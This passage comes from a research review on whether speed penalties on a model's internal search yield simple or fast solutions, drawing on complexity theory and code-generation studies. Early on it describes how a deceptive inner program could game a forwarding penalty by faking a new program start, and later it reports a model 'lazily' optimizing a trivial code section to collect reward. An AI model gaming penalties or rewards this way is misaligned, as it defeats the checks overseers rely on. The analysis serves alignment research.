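Even in principle, it needs strong assumptions. The model has to be deterministic, so that the copy repeats the original search, and training the copy on a new objective mustn't change the order in which it tries programs. The search also has to run its programs one at a time. If it interleaves them, shortening the run cuts a little time from each program, and there is no single starting point to find. The author thought interleaving would be rare under a speed penalty because switching between programs takes time. But a search that can give up on slow candidates sometimes saves far more time than it loses by switching.

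The fallback answer causes another problem when the second-to-last program fails. The best earlier answer then comes from some program before it, so the answer doesn't change at the right point. In the example, if the last useful answer came 3,000 steps before the last program started, the method would penalize about 3,050 steps instead of 50, including those spent on many failed candidates. Since most candidates in a long search fail, this would presumably happen often. Programs that build up their answers gradually cause the opposite error, because the answer may change at almost every cut.

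A deceptive program could exploit the method by doing most of its work and then appearing to start a new program just before the end. The author considered making the cuts at random points to catch such tricks, but didn't want safety to depend on outwitting a hostile model. Ordinary training could also produce this trick without any hostility because, as with explicit search, a model would minimize the penalty by doing all its work early and finishing with a program that prints the answer.

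### Is perfect forwarding too hard to compute?

The same author also argued, using the minimum circuit size problem, that a working solution might prove too much. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines the input to this problem as a number s and a table of a function's value for every possible input. The problem is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the function.

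If a training method ran in a reasonable time, applied a speed penalty that forwards, and found the smallest circuit for any task, it would solve the minimum circuit size problem efficiently. The author cited a 2020 theorem that connects this problem to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which private-key encryption depends on. The theorem assumes the unproved Universality Conjecture, so the author concluded that either the conjecture is false, or private-key encryption is impossible, or no training method can meet all three conditions.

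The conjecture is unnecessary. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* that the hardness of computing circuit size follows in a standard way from one-way functions alone. So if one-way functions exist, as ordinary cryptography assumes, no efficient method finds the smallest circuit for every function.

Training never uses a complete table, however, because even short inputs have too many possible values to list. A version that Goldberg and colleagues call Partial-MCSP is closer to training. The problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most s gates agrees with a given list of labelled examples. Cavalar and colleagues report that this version is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would prove that P = NP.

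This matters most for the inner search. For the minimal-circuit prior to have an exact fixed point, the inner search would have to find the smallest circuit that fits the examples in its input, within a single run of the model. The photograph-labelling model would have to solve an instance of Partial-MCSP every time it received a new set of photographs. Partial-MCSP is NP-hard, so a model under a speed penalty is very unlikely to contain a general solution to it.

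A penalty that is forwarded only approximately could still work if it got close enough to the smallest circuit to exclude deceptive ones. If the smallest honest circuit for a task has 10,000 gates and the smallest deceptive one has 10,200, a method that always comes within 1% of the minimum is safe, while one that comes within 5% offers no guarantee. As the December review noted, safety would then depend on the size of this gap, which nobody has measured.

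The hardness results for exact minima also concern worst-case tasks, or tasks built from cryptography. Goldberg and colleagues point out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The December review similarly conceded that the difficult cases might be too unusual to matter for real training. So the argument rules out a universal method that finds exact minima at every level, but not one that works well enough on the tasks people care about.

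Nobody appears to have published a direct attempt at the forwarding problem since December 2022. The closest later result is probably Achille and Soatto's weighted guessing, which applies something close to a speed prior inside the search, as forwarding requires. But they designed the search themselves and did not show that a penalty on computation would lead a trained model to use it.

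## 2020 to 2026: what real searches return when searching is costly

Researchers working on other problems have built many systems that search for a solution and then use it, and some measured how simple or fast the solution was. How these results bear on Hubinger's worry depends on what each experiment penalized. Some penalized the computation used by the search, some penalized the computation used by the solution, and several didn't penalize computation at all.

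### Why next-word training rewards simple inner models

In-context learning is when a model learns from examples in its input during a run. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argued in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that ordinary training to predict the next item already rewards a network for fitting simple models to those examples.

Their argument is about data compression. For a large dataset D, the shortest complete description has the length

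K(D) = K(p) − log₂ p(D),

where p is the process that generated the data and K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p. The last term is the number of bits it takes to encode the data with the help of p. A learner that minimized this sum would choose simple models that fit well, but nobody can compute K(p).

A method called prequential coding avoids the problem. The learner fits a model to the first i items, uses it to encode the next item, and then fits a new model. The total number of bits is

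L(D) = Σ_i −log₂ p_i(d_(i+1)),

where p_i is the model fitted to the first i items. This is exactly the sum of prediction errors that next-item training minimizes. The total is low if the learner predicts well after seeing only a few items, and a simple model needs fewer items to settle.

If a biased coin lands heads eight times in a row, a learner that predicts it from one pair of tallies, for heads and tails, needs 3.2 bits to encode the flips. A learner that keeps separate pairs for odd and even flips needs 4.6 bits, because it has only four flips to learn from for each pair. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the first learner needs 9.3 bits and the second still needs 4.6. So the training loss penalizes extra detail only where that detail doesn't help predict the data.

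To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained pairs of transformers on many small tasks, such as fitting curves to noisy points. One network in each pair had to predict the value at a new point, as in normal training. The other had to reproduce the value at a point it had already seen, so its training rewarded only a close fit. Both first had to compress their examples into a short summary, which kept the second network from copying the answer. Given 15 points, the second network drew complicated curves that followed the noise, while the first drew simpler ones closer to the true curves. With enough points, the two predicted new values equally well.

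Neither network was penalized for computation, and each had one pass through its layers to fit its model. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce an inner preference for simple solutions, but that preference appeared without any pressure for speed. The result also has limits. Small networks trained on the code-breaking game Mastermind did well, but GPT-4 predicted worse than a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each answer.

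### Where the inner preference comes from

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) examines a choice between two hypotheses that both fit the data. It uses random sequences of symbols called Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, the odds of the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the earlier two of those three symbols have no effect.

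After training on a mixture of both, a transformer predicted new order-1 sequences from its counts of pairs of symbols, and new order-3 sequences from its counts of runs of four. It did not fall back on the more flexible hypothesis, even though that would have covered both cases. The researchers explain this with a standard approximation, in which a hypothesis of order s pays a penalty of about

(V^s (V − 1) / 2) · log T

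for V symbols and a sequence of length T. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, that is about 25 bits for order 1 and 222 bits for order 3. The extra history has to improve the predictions by almost 200 bits before order 3 becomes the better bet.

The preference disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained a network only on order-3 chains, and the network used order-3 counts even for order-1 sequences. So its criterion for choosing among hypotheses depended on its mix of training tasks, and not just on a general bias toward simplicity in transformers or gradient descent. That suggests a way to influence an inner search without any penalty. If fast programs were the right answers to most training tasks, the search might learn to favor them. Nobody has shown this for speed, though, and experiments with these chains can't show it, since counting pairs and counting runs of four each take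 one pass through the sequence.

The same researchers gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, copying the first bit of the input and taking a majority vote of three other bits. GPT-4 followed the copying rule. Copying is both quicker and simpler, so this result doesn't distinguish a preference for speed from a preference for simplicity either.

Larger models are less consistent when they have to write out their hypotheses. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven language models incomplete descriptions of invented animals and categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain a list of observations. With real animals, a problem might be to explain why certain rats and squirrels are hairy, given that mammals are hairy. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains this, while "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" explain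 it with two.

An answer's score was the average number of times the explanations used each of its hypotheses, divided by the same average for the simplest answer. In one example, the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each used three times, so its average is 3. A longer answer also explains everything, but its five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. Its average is 2, so its score is 0.67.

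On the easiest problems, with one missing fact and a shallow tree of categories, every model was right more than 80% of the time. On harder problems, the models often found hypotheses that explained all the observations but weren't the simplest. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older model but still had the same problem. A common mistake was offering the observations themselves as hypotheses.

That mistake matters for Hubinger's step from "reachable" to "simple". Repeating the observations takes no search and passes the test of explaining them all, but it is about the longest explanation available. So a search that stops at the first acceptable answer can return something that is neither short nor elegant. Sun and Saparov did not penalize computation, so their results show what these models find by default.

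### Searches that save time by testing candidates briefly

Automated neural network design is an older case in which the search itself took a lot of computation. A program tries many network designs and returns one for engineers to train in full. Full training can take hundreds of passes through the data, so the searches popular around 2019 judged each design long before it was fully trained.

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined the results of five of these searches. Each search designs a small block of operations, called a cell, and builds the whole network from copies of it. The winning cells were wide and shallow, meaning that most operations connected directly to the cell's input instead of following one another. When the researchers rewired the cells at random, the narrower and deeper versions learned more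 slowly and less steadily, and one failed to learn at all at a high learning rate.

But the favored designs were not reliably better once fully trained. For four of the five searches, some of the 13 randomly rewired versions were more accurate than the original. Shu and colleagues also made the winning cells as wide and shallow as possible. For the cell from the DARTS search, error rose from 2.67% to 2.73% on one set of images and from 30.58% to 31.33% on another, but fell from 16.41% to 16.15% on a third.

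These differences are small, but the mechanism is clear. Suppose design A reaches 90% accuracy after five training passes and 94% after 600, while design B reaches 85% and then 95%. A search that stops at five passes picks A. Here, time pressure on the search affected the solution because training accounted for most of the work in each test. The search returned designs that were quick to train, which are not necessarily quick to run.

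Engineers who want a network that runs quickly have to specify that separately. They have designed searches, including MnasNet and ProxylessNAS (both cited by Shu and colleagues), around the hardware that will run the finished network. Such a search can score each design on its accuracy and its latency, the time it takes to produce an answer. If the search subtracts 0.1 points per millisecond, a design with 76% accuracy and a latency of 100 milliseconds scores 66 and ranks below one with 75% and 60 milliseconds, which scores 69. The search favors the faster design because engineers wrote a latency penalty into its criterion. This is not evidence that penalizing the search's own computation would have led it to penalize latency.

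### A charge that stops where the program starts

Language models that write programs are now the easiest place to look for an effect of speed pressure on the solution a search finds. The model's written reasoning is the search, and the program it then writes is the solution. Researchers measure the reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one case from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 103-token program. It used 1,496 of the reasoning tokens to choose a method and 2,923 to revise code.

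Developers who want less of this can penalize length. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses the factor

1 + α / length^γ

in its reward, where α and γ are settings that the trainers choose. If α is 100 and γ is 1, cutting a response from 200 tokens to 100 raises the factor from 1.5 to 2, while cutting one from 2,000 to 1,000 raises it only from 1.05 to 1.1. The penalty is therefore gentler on problems that need long reasoning.

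The penalty doesn't limit the program's running time, because the program runs outside the penalized computation. Any limit has to come from the task, as in programming contests, where the grader rejects programs that take too long.

A length penalty can also encourage a model to move work into programs. *ARM2* (2025) let a model run code as part of its reasoning, which cut the number of tokens substantially and improved the model's results. It also tested length penalties of different strengths, and strong ones lowered accuracy on mathematics problems because the model cut its reasoning short. The paper measured accuracy but not the speed of the code, and the saving in tokens comes partly from computation that the penalty doesn't count.

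*Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) uses the opposite arrangement, in which models work through algorithms step by step in words. In its example, a model has to update a short list of numbers and find the largest value in parts of it. The method programmers would choose for long lists took 695 tokens, and a more direct approach took 236. Since the model runs the method inside its reasoning, a length penalty would count every step and favor the direct approach. For a list with a million entries, the programmers' method would presumably take fewer tokens.

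### Does shorter reasoning lead to slower programs?

Even without a penalty, models often write slow programs. *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation, includes the problem of counting the triples of whole numbers from 1 to N in which every pair adds up to a multiple of K. One model wrote a program that checked all N³ triples. But all three numbers in such a triple must have the same remainder when divided by K, so a program only needs to count how many numbers have each remainder. If N is 1,000 and K is 10, the shared remainder must be 0 or 5. There are 100 numbers with each of those remainders, so the answer is 100³ + 100³, or 2 million, and finding it takes about a thousand steps instead of a billion.

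Hubinger's argument would predict the slow program, because that program follows directly from the wording of the problem and needs no insight. Such cases are common. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), inefficient algorithms accounted for 19.3% of AI agents' weaknesses on contest problems. One agent spent many steps moving between similar slow methods without finding a fundamentally faster one.

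Larger software projects show the same gap between working code and fast code. *GSO* (2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025) ask models to speed up existing software and compare the results with a human expert's. *SWE-fficiency* has 498 tasks from nine widely used code libraries. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) that Claude 4.5 Sonnet made correct changes on 81% of them but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, but the result shows that training for correct code doesn't automatically produce fast code.

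In the best available data, the length of a model's reasoning had almost nothing to do with the speed of the code it wrote. For *ConCuR*, Kong, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model write five kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, for each of 18,162 tasks. The correlation between reasoning length and kernel speed was −0.047, so a straight-line fit on length explains about 0.2% of the variation in speed. One might expect shorter reasoning to produce slower kernels, because the slow method is usually the first to come to mind. Kernels that followed shorter reasoning were also more often correct.

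This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hard tasks call for longer reasoning and may leave less room for a speedup, which could hide a benefit from longer reasoning within each task. The model that wrote the kernels had already been trained with a reward for speed, so it may have known which methods were fast without having to work them out. It also wasn't penalized for length, so the variation in reasoning length came from chance and from the tasks.

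Kong and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, one on the shortest pieces of reasoning in their collection and one on the longest. The first copy then produced about 7% less reasoning.

| Share of first attempts that were correct and faster than the standard version | Trained on the shortest reasoning | Trained on the longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 10% | 7% |
| Combined operations | 26% | 27% |

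This comparison shows no sign that less reasoning makes the programs slower. But the difference in reasoning length was small, and the two copies had also learned from different problems, because the shortest reasoning tends to come from the easiest tasks.

Even a much larger cut in reasoning may not reduce the number of correct programs. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested seven fairly small models with a limit of 32,000 tokens per problem. The models sometimes reached the limit without giving an answer, often because they were looping. Models prone to this could do about as well with reasoning switched off. The study covers correctness and token use, so the programs that are still correct after such a cut might run faster or slower than the rest.

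### Rewarding the program for its speed

Charging for the program's run time puts the pressure directly on the found solution. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, did this for the model that later wrote the kernels in *ConCuR*. An incorrect kernel scored nothing, and a correct one scored

0.3 + (time of the standard version / time of the new kernel).

A kernel as fast as the standard version scored 1.3, and one twice as fast scored 2.3. The model could revise its kernel several times after seeing the results of each attempt. It was tested on 100 new tasks, with 16 series of attempts at each. The share it solved rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the standard version.

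That average counts an unsolved task as zero, so part of the improvement comes from solving more tasks. Dividing it by the share of tasks solved gives average speeds of about 0.95 before training and 1.34 after. The kernels themselves also seem to have become faster, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

Baronio and colleagues also tried penalizing the length of the model's responses, but dropped the penalty because it "degrades our model's performance during training". They give no figures and don't say whether the kernels became slower, less often correct, or both. In the main run, without this penalty, responses shortened, then lengthened again as the model attempted more sophisticated kernels, and the researchers raised the response limit from about 16,000 tokens to 22,000. This fits the idea that fast programs take more effort to find. If so, a penalty on long reasoning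 would work against a reward for fast kernels.

Chambon and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between training that rewards only correctness and training that also rewards speed. They counted a program as a success only if it was correct and at least as fast as a set share of human solutions. When programs had to rank among the fastest 30%, simply adding run time to the reward raised the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

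The main obstacle was measurement. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances on the machine could hide the differences between programs. Rerunning the same program on the machines that were also doing the training moved its rank among human solutions by 41 percentage points on average. The researchers wrote larger tests, moved the timing to separate machines, and compared each program with human solutions to the same problem. With these changes, their 32-billion-parameter model met the fastest-30% standard 30.9% of the time, compared with 13.7% when training rewarded only correctness. The share of correct programs stayed about the same.

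Direct pressure works, but a model can respond to a poorly chosen reward without making its programs much faster. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a case of "lazy optimization" in which the model rewrote a part that took up only 0.014% of the total run time. The remedy was an extra reward for rewriting the parts that take the most time, and in a better example the model's kernels covered 86% of the run time. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), rewarding the raw ratio of run times produced clearly slower kernels than rewarding fixed milestones, though a similar share were correct.

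*Afterburner* (2025) trains a model to improve existing code, using measurements of its performance. According to Chambon and colleagues, this made the programs more efficient overall but raised the share that were slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied the penalty on a model's search and then measured how fast the resulting solutions run. Studies of length penalties measure accuracy and token counts, and studies of program speed vary the reward for the program instead of the penalty on the search.

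| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *ARM2* | Strength of the length penalty | Accuracy |
| Kong and colleagues | Length of reasoning, without a penalty | Correctness and speed of kernels |
| Baronio and colleagues, side test | Length penalty on or off | "Performance", without figures |
| Chambon and colleagues | Reward for fast programs | Correctness and speed of programs |

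Researchers could run the experiment with existing technology. They could train copies of one model on the same programming problems, each with no length penalty, a mild one or a strong one, and reward only correct programs. Each problem should have a short, slow solution and a longer, fast one, as counting triples does. The tests should allow enough time for the slow solution to pass, since a strict time limit would directly favor fast programs.

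The comparison would have to use only problems that every copy solves. Suppose the copy without a penalty solves 80 easy problems with programs that take 1 second and 20 hard ones with programs that take 10 seconds, averaging 2.8 seconds. A penalized copy solves only the easy problems, with programs that take 1.5 seconds. Its average is lower, even though its programs are 50% slower on every problem both copies solve.

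A second round could add the program's run time to the penalty and vary how often the program runs. Suppose the fast method takes 500 extra tokens to find and saves 2 seconds per run, and the penalty is 0.001 points per token and 0.01 points per second. The extra reasoning then adds 0.5 points and each run saves 0.02, so the savings equal the added penalty after 25 runs. If the argument about reuse is right, models that train with many more runs than this should learn to look for fast programs, and models that train with fewer should not.

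Programs are easy to time, but Hubinger's argument also covers solutions that run inside the network. To test these, researchers could train small networks that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, and penalize each pass. The training sequences would fit two rules equally well, a short rule that takes many passes to apply and a longer one that takes few. Testing the network on new sequences where the rules disagree would show which one it had learned. If most of the penalty comes from the search, the bias toward the quick rule should weaken as the number of rules the network has to search through grows.
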